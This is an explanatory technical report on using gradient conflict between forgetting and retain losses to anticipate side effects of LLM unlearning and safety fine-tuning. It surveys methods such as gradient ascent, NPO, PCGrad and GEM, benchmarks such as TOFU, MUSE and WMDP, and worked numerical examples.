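# Gradient interference as a test for side effects of unlearning and safety fine-tuning

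## The two gradients and what their angle measures

Gradient interference is the effect that a training update for one objective has on the loss of another. Researchers estimate it by comparing the gradients of the two losses. The idea comes from multi-task learning, where one neural network learns several tasks at once. Researchers now also apply it to language models that developers change after the main training, when they try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous knowledge (unlearning) or train the models to refuse harmful requests (safety fine-tuning). Either change can damage abilities that developers didn't mean to change. Computing the two gradients takes little more than two passes over some sample data, so comparing them might reveal the damage before it happens, or at least while there is still time to change the update.

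### Parameters, loss and the update step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Together they form one long vector, $\theta$, which has a few billion entries in most unlearning experiments.

A loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The ordinary loss for language models is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, averaged over the examples. The loss is low when the model gives the correct text a high probability.

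The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. As a vector it points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the parameters the other way. One update step of size $h$, for a loss with gradient $g$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,g.$$

Fine-tuning repeats this step on small batches of data. Unlearning runs can be short. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used about 60 steps for the runs they studied most closely in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*.

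### What unlearning and safety fine-tuning change

Unlearning starts from a trained model and a forget set, the examples whose associated knowledge or behaviour should be removed. The clean solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without those examples, but this takes far too much compute for a large model. Practical methods instead fine-tune the existing model to get a similar result. Wang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "similar" in the literature. It can mean that the model should behave as if it had never seen the forget set, or that the update should erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible.

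The retain set is a sample that represents everything the model should keep. In an artificial benchmark it can be the rest of the training data, but nobody can list everything a real model should keep, so choosing the set takes judgement. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, using Wikitext, a general corpus of Wikipedia articles, as their retain set. They had also collected biology and computing texts for this purpose, but their method worked better with Wikitext because retain text too close to the forget set taught the model the unwanted knowledge again.

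Safety fine-tuning changes how a model answers. In its simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train on the pairs with the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against malicious use, but note that adversarial prompts can get around it. They argue for unlearning because a model without the knowledge can't reveal it even if such an attack succeeds. The difference between the two methods hardly matters for the gradient comparison. The safety loss replaces the forgetting loss, and the ordinary loss on general tasks serves as the retain loss.

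### Losses that make a model forget

Gradient ascent is the most basic unlearning method. It takes the ordinary loss on the forget set, $L(D_f)$, and pushes it up. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write this as minimising the negative of the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L(D_f) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer to forget. This loss has no floor. The probability of an answer can always shrink further, and in a simple classifier Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient keeps a constant size even on examples that the model has already forgotten. They describe the result as catastrophic collapse: the model drifts away from its starting point and begins to produce gibberish. In one of their experiments forgetting was at its best after six gradient steps and then got rapidly worse.

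Gradient difference adds the ordinary retain loss as a counterweight:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L(D_f) + \lambda\,L(D_r).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is usually set to 1, and choosing it well is a separate problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, point out that the forgetting term tends to dominate the updates anyway, so the model can still lose much of what the second term is meant to protect.

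Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They treat each forget example as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's probability and $\beta$ for a constant that the experimenter sets,

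$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The gradient is easier to read than the loss. It equals the gradient-ascent gradient with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

Once the model has forgotten an example, $p_\theta$ is far below $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is close to zero, so the example contributes almost nothing to the update. In a logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

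At the first step $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so every weight is 1 and the two methods have the same gradient. Any test that uses only the original model's gradients will therefore give the same result for gradient ascent and NPO, even though gradient ascent collapses and NPO mostly does not.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines it as pushing the activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector while keeping those on retain text close to the original model's.

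### The first-order estimate

Let $L_r$ be the ordinary loss on the retain set, and let $g_r$, the retain gradient, be its gradient. Let $g_f$, the forgetting gradient, be the gradient of the loss that the unlearning procedure minimises. How much does one unlearning step change $L_r$?

For any small move $\delta$ in the parameters, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_r(\theta + \delta) \approx L_r(\theta) + g_r \cdot \delta.$$

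Each entry of $g_r$ is the slope of the retain loss in one parameter. Multiply it by the distance that the parameter moves, add up over all parameters, and the sum is the change in loss. An unlearning step makes the move $\delta = -h\,g_f$, so

$$L_r(\theta - h\,g_f) - L_r(\theta) \approx -h\,(g_f \cdot g_r).$$

If the dot product is negative, the step raises the retain loss, which is called gradient conflict. If it is positive, the step lowers the retain loss, and if it is zero, the step has no first-order effect. Wang and colleagues base the *GRU* method on this estimate and state its assumption that the loss is close to linear over the length of the step. The estimate leaves out curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the parameters move.

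Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$, $g_f = (-3, 4)$ and $h = 0.1$. The dot product is $(-3)(1) + (4)(0) = -3$, so the step has the side effect of raising the retain loss by about $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. Computing the step directly gives the same result. The parameters change by $-0.1 \times (-3, 4) = (0.3, -0.4)$, and the retain loss has slope 1 in the first parameter and slope 0 in the second, so it rises by 0.3. By the same estimate as for the retain loss, the forgetting loss falls by about $h\,\|g_f\|^2 = 0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$.

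Papers often report the cosine similarity instead of the dot product. This is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(g_f, g_r) = \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|}.$$

The cosine runs from $-1$ (exactly opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). In the example the lengths are 5 and 1, and the cosine is $-3/5 = -0.6$. The cosine can be compared across models and batches whose gradients have very different sizes, but the damage also depends on those sizes. If $g_f$ shrinks to $(-0.3, 0.4)$, the cosine is still $-0.6$, while the expected rise in the retain loss drops from 0.3 to 0.03. If $g_f$ is instead $(-3, 40)$, the cosine is only about $-0.07$, but the expected rise is still 0.3. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence of little damage when the forgetting gradient is large, and gradient ascent tends to produce large gradients.

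The estimate assumes plain gradient descent, but most experiments in this field use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the actual step doesn't point exactly along $-g_f$. The Taylor expansion still holds with the actual step as $\delta$, but the cosine between the two raw gradients doesn't exactly describe the effect of that step.

### Which sign means conflict

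Papers use opposite signs for the same finding, depending on which gradient they compare with the retain gradient. Some use the gradient of the unlearning loss, as above. Others use the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget data. For gradient ascent, these two gradients are exact negatives because $L_{\text{GA}} = -L(D_f)$. In the example, the ordinary gradient on the forget data is $(3, -4)$ and its cosine with $g_r$ is $+0.6$, but the damage is still 0.3.

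With the ordinary gradient, then, a positive cosine means conflict. Learning the forget data would also help with the retain data, so unlearning the first hurts performance on the second. Conflict is so common in unlearning because different bodies of text often support each other during training.

From here on, $g_f$ means the gradient of the loss that the update minimises, and a negative cosine or dot product means conflict. For gradient difference, whose loss already contains a retain term, $g_f$ is the gradient of the forgetting term alone unless the text states otherwise. Results from papers with the other convention appear with the sign flipped. The flip is exact only for gradient ascent. NPO weights the examples unequally after the first step, so its gradient is no longer just the negative of the ordinary loss's gradient, and RMU's loss does not contain the ordinary loss at all. Both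 *GRU* and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* use the same convention as this report. The derivation in *GRU* has a plus sign in front of the step in its estimate, but the paper's update rule has a minus, and its conclusion fits the minus.

### How the benchmarks score forgetting and retention

The estimate predicts a change in loss, but the side effects that matter to a developer are measured drops in ability. For unlearning, these measurements come mostly from three benchmarks.

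In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors with the help of GPT-4 and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns about all 200 through fine-tuning, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. No other training data mentions these people, so the experimenters know where the knowledge came from and can use little compute to train a comparison model without the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

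TOFU measures forgetting with a score called forget quality. Each forget question gets a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the comparison model's. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, and above 0.05 the test finds no significant difference between the models. A badly damaged model also fails, because it does not resemble the comparison model. TOFU measures retention with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine numbers: three measures of answer quality, each taken on the retained authors, on real authors and on general world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, model utility falls close to zero if any one of the nine does.

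One of those measures is ROUGE, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Maini and colleagues found that ROUGE fell on questions about real authors while the probability of the correct answer held steady. A loss-based estimate would miss this kind of damage because the loss depends only on that probability.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text: BBC news articles in one task, the Harry Potter novels in the other. They score forgetting in three ways:

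- VerbMem gives the model the opening of a forget passage and compares its continuation with the original.
- KnowMem scores answers to questions about the content.
- PrivLeak tests whether an outsider could detect that the forget text was once in the training data, relative to a retrained model, with zero as the ideal.

The third is the least reliable, because the detection test it relies on can vary a lot between random samples of data, as *EvoMU* (2026) cautions. Retention is the KnowMem score on the retain set, which for the novels consists of fan-wiki articles about the series. The benchmark also covers larger forget sets and repeated removal requests. The forget and retain scores have to be read together. In *GROM* (2026), gradient ascent and gradient difference were among the methods that brought the memorization scores on the forget set to zero, but they also cut the retain score to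 0.00 and 0.13, respectively.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), from Li and colleagues, consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, and another version of the paper has 4,157. Forgetting is measured by how far accuracy drops towards 25%, the level of random guessing. Retention is measured by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by performance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. WMDP has no retrained model to compare with, so a method scores better on forgetting the more it erases, whereas TOFU measures how closely the result matches a retrained model.

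The baselines in the WMDP paper show how large side effects can be. The 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr starts at 65.5% on the biosecurity questions, 58.5% on MMLU and 7.33 on MT-Bench. LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with other terms, lowered the biosecurity score only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 45.2% and MT-Bench to 1.00. CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers activations towards those of a "novice", lowered the biosecurity score to 29.3%, with MMLU at 57.0% and MT-Bench at 7.20.

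Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude from their survey that the benchmarks capture suppressed behaviour well but cannot certify that knowledge has been removed if someone is determined to recover it. This criticism applies to the forgetting scores, while side effects show up in the retention scores. A more relevant concern here is that the original experiments used models that are now small and old, such as Llama-2-7B, Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current systems.

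### Why shared parameters make interference possible

The dot product is a sum with one term per parameter, and a parameter contributes to it only if both losses depend on that parameter. Suppose the retain loss depends only on the first parameter and the forgetting loss only on the second. Then $g_r$ might be $(1, 0)$ and $g_f$ might be $(0, 4)$, which gives a dot product of zero. The update then leaves the retain loss exactly unchanged, however large the step, because it doesn't change the first parameter. In the running example, with $g_f = (-3, 4)$, the 4 is harmless because the retain loss doesn't depend on the second parameter. All the damage comes from the $-3$, the component for the parameter that both losses depend on, and projection methods work by removing that component.

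Two gradients must share parameters to interfere, but sharing parameters does not guarantee interference. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ use the same two parameters, but their dot product is zero because the contributions from the two parameters cancel.

Ordinary language models offer no such separation. Text about viruses and text about cooking pass through the same weights, and Shankar and colleagues describe knowledge in these models as distributed and entangled across parameters, with no identifiable unit to remove. Benchmark results are consistent with this. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the TOFU data from Llama-2-7B, answers about the retained fictitious authors got worse quickly, answers about real authors got worse more slowly, and answers about world facts hardly changed. With CUT, Li and colleagues also found that more closely related knowledge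 suffered more. Virology and computer security scores fell steeply, while college biology and college computer science scores held up. The steep drops barely showed in the MMLU average, which fell by a point and a half. Neither group reports measurements of the gradients involved, so shared parameters are a plausible but undemonstrated explanation.

The virology result also shows a weakness in the test. CUT's retain set was Wikitext, and a retain gradient from general encyclopedia articles could easily be orthogonal to the forgetting gradient even as the model loses knowledge of a neighbouring field. Maini and colleagues suggest choosing retain data close in meaning to the forget set, so that the test covers the knowledge most at risk. But Li and colleagues found that training on close retain data brought the unwanted knowledge back. The two recommendations are compatible if researchers train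 on one retain set and use another, closer to the forget set, to compute $g_r$ as a check.

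## Gradient surgery in multi-task learning

Researchers were checking each update against a sample of what the model should keep before language-model unlearning existed. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) did this in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and tends to lose the earlier tasks as it learns the later ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

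Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores a few examples from every task. At each step on the current task $t$, it computes the gradient $g$ of the current loss and a gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of each earlier task $k$. The stored examples play the part of the retain set. By the first-order estimate, the step will not raise the loss on task $k$ as long as $g \cdot g_k \geq 0$. If one or more tasks fail this condition, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that satisfies it for all of them:

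$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|g - \tilde g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \geq 0 \ \text{ for all } k < t.$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato could have trained on the stored examples as well, but the network would have overfitted to so small a sample. The inequality also allows the old losses to fall. Solving the optimization problem takes little compute because an equivalent form has one variable per earlier task instead of one per parameter. Most of the extra time goes to computing a gradient for every earlier task at every step. On one set of digit tasks, training took 135 seconds with GEM and 11 without it.

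Those tasks were 20 versions of a handwritten-digit problem, each with the images rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy over all 20 was 86% with GEM and 53% for the same network without protection. Learning later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 5 points with GEM and lowered it by 8 points without it. After five passes, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2 points even with GEM, so the protection was good but inexact. It also depended on the number of stored examples. On 20 image-recognition tasks, final accuracy rose from 48.7% to 65.4% as the memory grew from 200 examples to 5,120.

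### Projecting conflicting gradients

In ordinary multi-task learning all the tasks are present from the start and none has priority over the others. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method for this setting called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It compares the gradients of two tasks, $g_i$ and $g_j$, and leaves them alone if their cosine is zero or positive. If the cosine is negative, it changes the first gradient to

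$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j.$$

The subtracted term is the component of $g_i$ along $g_j$. The remainder is orthogonal to $g_j$, so to first order it has no effect on task $j$. With a single earlier task, the same formula gives GEM's closest permitted vector. But GEM changes only the new task's gradient, while PCGrad also projects $g_j$ against the original $g_i$ and then adds the two results.

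With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each task's gradient against the others one at a time, in random order. The order matters because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Suppose $g_1 = (-1, -1)$, $g_2 = (1, 0)$ and $g_3 = (-1, 1)$. Projecting $g_1$ first against $g_2$ and then against $g_3$ gives $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which conflicts with $g_2$ again. The reverse order gives $(0, -1)$, which conflicts with $g_3$. GEM requires an update that conflicts with neither $g_2$ nor $g_3$. The closest such vector to $g_1$ is zero, so GEM would make no update.

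*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that if PCGrad needs the random order to work well, removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. The paper also objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse.

### The projection in the worked example

In the example from the previous section, with $g_r = (1, 0)$, $g_f = (-3, 4)$ and a step size of 0.1, projecting the forgetting gradient gives

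$$(-3, 4) - \frac{-3}{1}\,(1, 0) = (0, 4).$$

A step in the direction opposite this vector leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. It reduces the forgetting loss by $0.1 \times (-3, 4) \cdot (0, 4) = 1.6$, compared with 2.5 before the projection, so the projected step keeps 64% of the reduction. In general, the share kept is $1 - \cos^2(g_f, g_r)$, which here is $1 - 0.36$. This share falls quickly as the gradients become more opposed, to 19% at a cosine of $-0.9$.

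PCGrad also projects the retain gradient against the forgetting gradient, which gives $(1, 0) + \tfrac{3}{25}(-3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48)$. Adding the two projected gradients gives $(0.64, 4.48)$. Without surgery the sum is $(-2, 4)$, which is the gradient-difference update with $\lambda = 1$.

| Vector used for the step | Retain loss | Forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|
| $g_f$ alone, $(-3, 4)$ | +0.3 | −2.5 |
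| Projected $g_f$, $(0, 4)$ | 0 | −1.6 |
| Plain sum, $(-2, 4)$ | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| PCGrad, $(0.64, 4.48)$ | −0.064 | −1.6 |

The plain sum still damages retention, because the forgetting gradient is five times as long as the retain gradient. PCGrad lowers both losses, but it reduces their total by only 1.664, compared with 2.0 for the plain sum. To first order, then, surgery slows progress on the total, so any benefit to the total must come from higher-order effects.

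### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues accept this point. They write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since the average gradient is the right direction for lowering the average loss. In their account the harm comes from three conditions occurring together, which they call the "tragic triad":

- The gradients point in opposed directions, with a negative cosine.
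- Their lengths are very unequal, so one task dominates the sum.
- The combined loss has high curvature in the direction of the step.

Curvature matters because it can make the dominant task improve less than the first-order estimate and the other task worsen more. In a two-parameter example with steep, curved valleys, Yu and colleagues show the Adam optimizer stalling at a point where all three conditions hold.

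They make the claim precise for two tasks. They measure how similar the gradients are in length with

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2},$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. They then prove that one PCGrad step gives a total loss at least as low as one ordinary step if the cosine is at most $-\Phi$, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. The curvature has to reach $\xi L$, where $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the total loss can change and

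$$\xi = (1 - \cos^2)\,\frac{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}{\|g_1 + g_2\|^2}.$$

The worked example meets the first requirement, since $\Phi$ is about 0.38 and the cosine is $-0.6$. But $\xi = 0.64 \times 32/20 = 1.024$, so the curvature would have to exceed its upper limit. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that PCGrad helps here, even though the gradients conflict and differ fivefold in length. PCGrad might still help, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but a negative cosine alone does not prove that it will.

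### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on image networks and simulated robots. The largest gains were in reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a robot arm. A policy trained with PCGrad and soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, solved all 10 tasks in the smaller version of Meta-World and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. Without PCGrad, a single shared policy learned fewer than half of the tasks in either version. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

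The gains on image tasks were smaller. CIFAR-100 has 100 image classes in 20 groups, and Yu and colleagues made each group a task. A single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independent networks, and adding PCGrad to a stronger architecture raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, average error was 8.69% with PCGrad and 8.95% with an earlier multi-task method. On NYUv2, which has three tasks on indoor scenes, PCGrad had the best score on eight of nine measures, but Yu and colleagues took the competing scores from an earlier paper.

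An ablation suggests that PCGrad's change to the gradient's direction matters more than its change to the length. Yu and colleagues tested each change separately. Both versions did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse. The evidence for the triad is weaker. They tracked its three conditions on two robot tasks for the first 100 iterations and found them common until the policy began to learn the second task, and rarer afterward. This fits their explanation, but a correlation in one pair of tasks can't show that the triad held learning back.

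### Does conflict predict final performance?

If gradient conflict causes harm, models should do worse on tasks with more of it. Researchers usually look for negative transfer, where a model trained on several tasks does worse on one of them than a model trained on that task alone.

Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, studied this in T5, a language model that handles every task as text in, text out. They compared it with versions that had a separate output module for each task, using one collection of eight language tasks and another of nine. Joint training lowered the average score on the first collection and raised it on the second, by similar amounts for both designs. Conflict in gradient direction was also similar across the designs, which is compatible with a link between directional conflict and transfer. Conflict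 in gradient length differed between the designs without a matching difference in transfer. Removing the prompts that told the model which task it was doing slightly reduced conflict in direction towards the end of training, but it also lowered scores on every task. They conclude that conflict, particularly in gradient length, is "rarely predictive of negative transfer". However, they compared only a handful of model designs, and they still recommend research on reducing conflict.

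A larger study the next year found that gradient conflict had some predictive value. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) measured the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine as image networks trained. When the share was high, as in early training, the model usually performed poorly, but below that level the share had little relation to performance. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training, while the loss kept falling. The share also depended heavily on the learning rate and hardly at all on model size, even though model size affected how much the tasks gained from joint training.

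Royer and colleagues also tested PCGrad itself. On DomainNet, which has the same 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, a small network averaged 42.8% with PCGrad, 46.8% with a plain average of the losses, and more still with tuned fixed weights. They note that PCGrad was not designed for this kind of problem. On CelebA, which should suit PCGrad, it was almost level with the plain average, at 91.18% and 91.23% respectively for one network. The 2020 comparison on CelebA had tested PCGrad against another multi-task method, not the plain average.

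Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) ran the most direct test in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* They trained each of three target tasks from CIFAR-100 alongside many random sets of other tasks, from 2 to 20 tasks in all. They measured conflict as the cosine between the target's gradient and the summed gradient of all tasks. More conflict was associated with worse optimization by several measures, including a sharper loss surface, where small parameter changes could raise the loss more. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on unseen images. For one target, recognising kinds of fish, the companion tasks with the greatest conflict gave the best accuracy.

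I would give this result a lot of weight, but I have one reservation about the measure. The cosine between one task's gradient and the summed gradient falls as tasks are added, whether or not any pair conflicts. If the gradients are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine is about 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for 20.

 Some of the apparent conflict in the larger sets may therefore reflect only their size.

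Later work has not settled the matter. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) found no valid correlation between the dot product of two tasks' gradients and how unevenly the tasks performed. How closely each task's gradient matched the combined update seemed to matter more. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports harm without clear conflict. The share of variance in alloy hardness that its model explained fell from 0.83 to 0.67 as the researchers added data on electrical resistivity, yet the average cosines between the tasks' gradients were close to zero. An average over a whole training run can hide conflicts at single steps, but a developer who relied on it would have missed the damage. *CRLoMTL* (2026) nevertheless still describes the negative dot product as a common indicator of task conflict.

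Defenders of the premise have two good replies. The first is that Yu and colleagues blamed the triad in the original paper, while most of these studies test only the angle. The 2024 experiments weaken this reply somewhat, because the loss surface got sharper as conflict increased, without a corresponding change in accuracy on unseen images. The second reply is that all the critical studies use supervised learning, while PCGrad had its largest gains in reinforcement learning.

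The second reply is that researchers often measure conflict badly. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compared gradient cosines with the measured relations between tasks on SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects. The correlation was 0.94 when every task used the same molecules. It weakened steadily as the researchers split the molecules into separate sets, because the cosine then also reflected differences between the molecules. Forget and retain sets share no examples, so a cosine between their gradients is poor evidence of how two bodies of knowledge are related in general. The cosine can still estimate how a step changes the retain loss, because that estimate doesn't require shared examples. But the 0.94 correlation is with task relations, so it doesn't show whether conflict predicts a loss of performance.

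These criticisms don't refute the first-order estimate, because it concerns the training loss after one small step, while the critics measured accuracy after a full training run. Unlearning falls between the two. It starts from a trained model and can take only a few dozen steps, so fewer steps separate the gradient from the outcome than in the multi-task studies, but developers still judge the outcome by how well the model answers new questions.

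### When one of the tasks is destructive

PCGrad treats its tasks symmetrically. It removes the part of each task's gradient that would hurt the other, which makes sense if a developer wants both abilities and will accept a compromise. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that retention is the main task in unlearning, and forgetting is an extra task that should not harm it. On this view there is no reason to project the retain gradient. In the worked example, projecting only $g_f$ gives $(1, 4)$, which lowers the retain loss by 0.1 instead of PCGrad's 0.064, but reduces progress on forgetting from 1.6 to 1.3. This approach is closer to GEM, which protects old tasks from a new one and never the reverse. Wang and colleagues cite both PCGrad and GEM as forerunners of the one-sided projection in *GRU*.

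Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two tasks whose losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, but the gradient-ascent loss is not convex even where the ordinary loss is, and it has no lower bound. Projection also does not limit the length of the forgetting gradient. If $g_f$ were $(-3, 400)$, the projected gradient would be $(0, 400)$, which is still harmless by the first-order estimate but long enough for curvature to matter a great deal.

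Conflict is also likely to be more persistent in unlearning. *PiKE* (2025) describes gradient conflict as low in its setting, language-model pre-training on several data sources. Unlearning turns any agreement between gradients, for instance on grammar, into conflict. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that forgetting gradients can contain components related to general language ability.

When the two gradients are exactly opposed, both of PCGrad's projections are zero and the update stops. The convergence theorem allows for this, so PCGrad can stop short of the optimum. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because random batches make the gradients noisy. In unlearning, such a stop would mean that any small step towards forgetting along the available gradient also raises the retain loss. Noise in the batches would let the update continue without removing this conflict.

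## Combining the two objectives with a fixed weight

Most researchers who work on unlearning don't correct the gradients at all. They multiply the retain loss by a constant, add it to the forgetting loss and minimise the total:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda\,L_r(\theta).$$

*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia et al., 2025) describes this fixed-weight objective as the formulation in almost all earlier work on language-model unlearning. Gradient difference is one version, and researchers usually add a retain term to NPO and RMU in the same way. The weight $\lambda$ stays constant throughout training, regardless of how the two gradients change. If a well-chosen constant protects retained abilities as effectively as correcting the update at every step, there is little reason to compute two gradients during training, except to measure damage to those abilities.

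### The case for a plain weighted sum

Training on a single combined loss takes only one backward pass per step and doesn't require storing a separate gradient for each task. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested the simplest version, a plain sum with every weight equal to 1, against PCGrad and several other optimizers that process each task's gradient separately. They suspected that earlier papers had given the plain sum too little regularization (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters). They therefore used the same experimental pipeline for every method, chose models on validation data and reported accuracy on separate test data.

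No optimizer clearly beat the plain sum on any of three image benchmarks: pairs of overlapping digits, CelebA face attributes, and Cityscapes street scenes. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped, with ten runs per method on the digits but only three on CelebA. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum on CelebA, which has 40 tasks, and 30% longer on Cityscapes.

The robot-arm results matter more because PCGrad's largest original gains came from reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with standard single-task techniques, such as a larger store of past experience and more careful scaling of the rewards. The plain sum then did about as well as PCGrad on the 10 tasks of Meta-World. On the 50-task version, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. A run there took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.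 Kurin and colleagues believe the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards weren't normalised. These results weaken the defence that PCGrad's critics had only looked at supervised learning. We can't conclude from overlapping intervals and a few runs that the two methods are equally good, but PCGrad has no demonstrated advantage to justify its longer running time.

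Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also varied the weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate from English into two languages, keeping the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. They tried the weighted sum with nine mixing ratios and six learning rates for each, and PCGrad and similar methods with the same six learning rates. For French and Chinese, the results of PCGrad and every similar method fell on the curve of best trade-offs that the weighted sums produced. The result was the same for French and German. For French and Romanian, which had 41 million and 610,000 training examples respectively, a weighted sum with a 30/70 split gave better test results on both languages than any of the other methods.

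The weighted sum had 54 runs in this comparison, and PCGrad had six. That is reasonable for testing whether PCGrad can reach a compromise that no weighted sum can, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum finds a good compromise with as little compute. Methods that compute a gradient for each task ran at about 5 steps per second instead of 12, so PCGrad's six runs took about as long as 14 weighted-sum runs, still far fewer than 54.

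Xin and colleagues also tracked the weights that PCGrad and related methods implicitly gave each task. In most runs these weights barely changed, so the methods behaved much like using a fixed weight.

Their CelebA experiments show the risk of small tuning budgets. The weighted sum had a test error of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%, but the choice of learning rate and regularization mattered much more than the choice of method. In the translation experiments, moving a sparse grid of three learning rates up or down changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear to beat a baseline simply because its developers tuned it more thoroughly.

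### What the weight controls

If the two losses depend on separate parameters, the choice of $\lambda$ hardly matters. Let the forgetting loss depend only on $a$ and the retain loss only on $b$. The total is $L_f(a) + \lambda L_r(b)$, and its minimum is the same for every positive $\lambda$, because the best $a$ doesn't depend on $b$. A larger $\lambda$ only makes $b$ move faster, and the rescaling in Adam-type optimizers largely cancels that effect.

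With shared parameters, the weight determines where training ends up. Take one parameter with $L_f = (\theta - 1)^2$ and $L_r = \theta^2$. Forgetting is best at $\theta = 1$ and retention at $\theta = 0$. The weighted sum has its minimum at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda},$$

which is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.25 for $\lambda = 3$. No weight gives both losses their best value.

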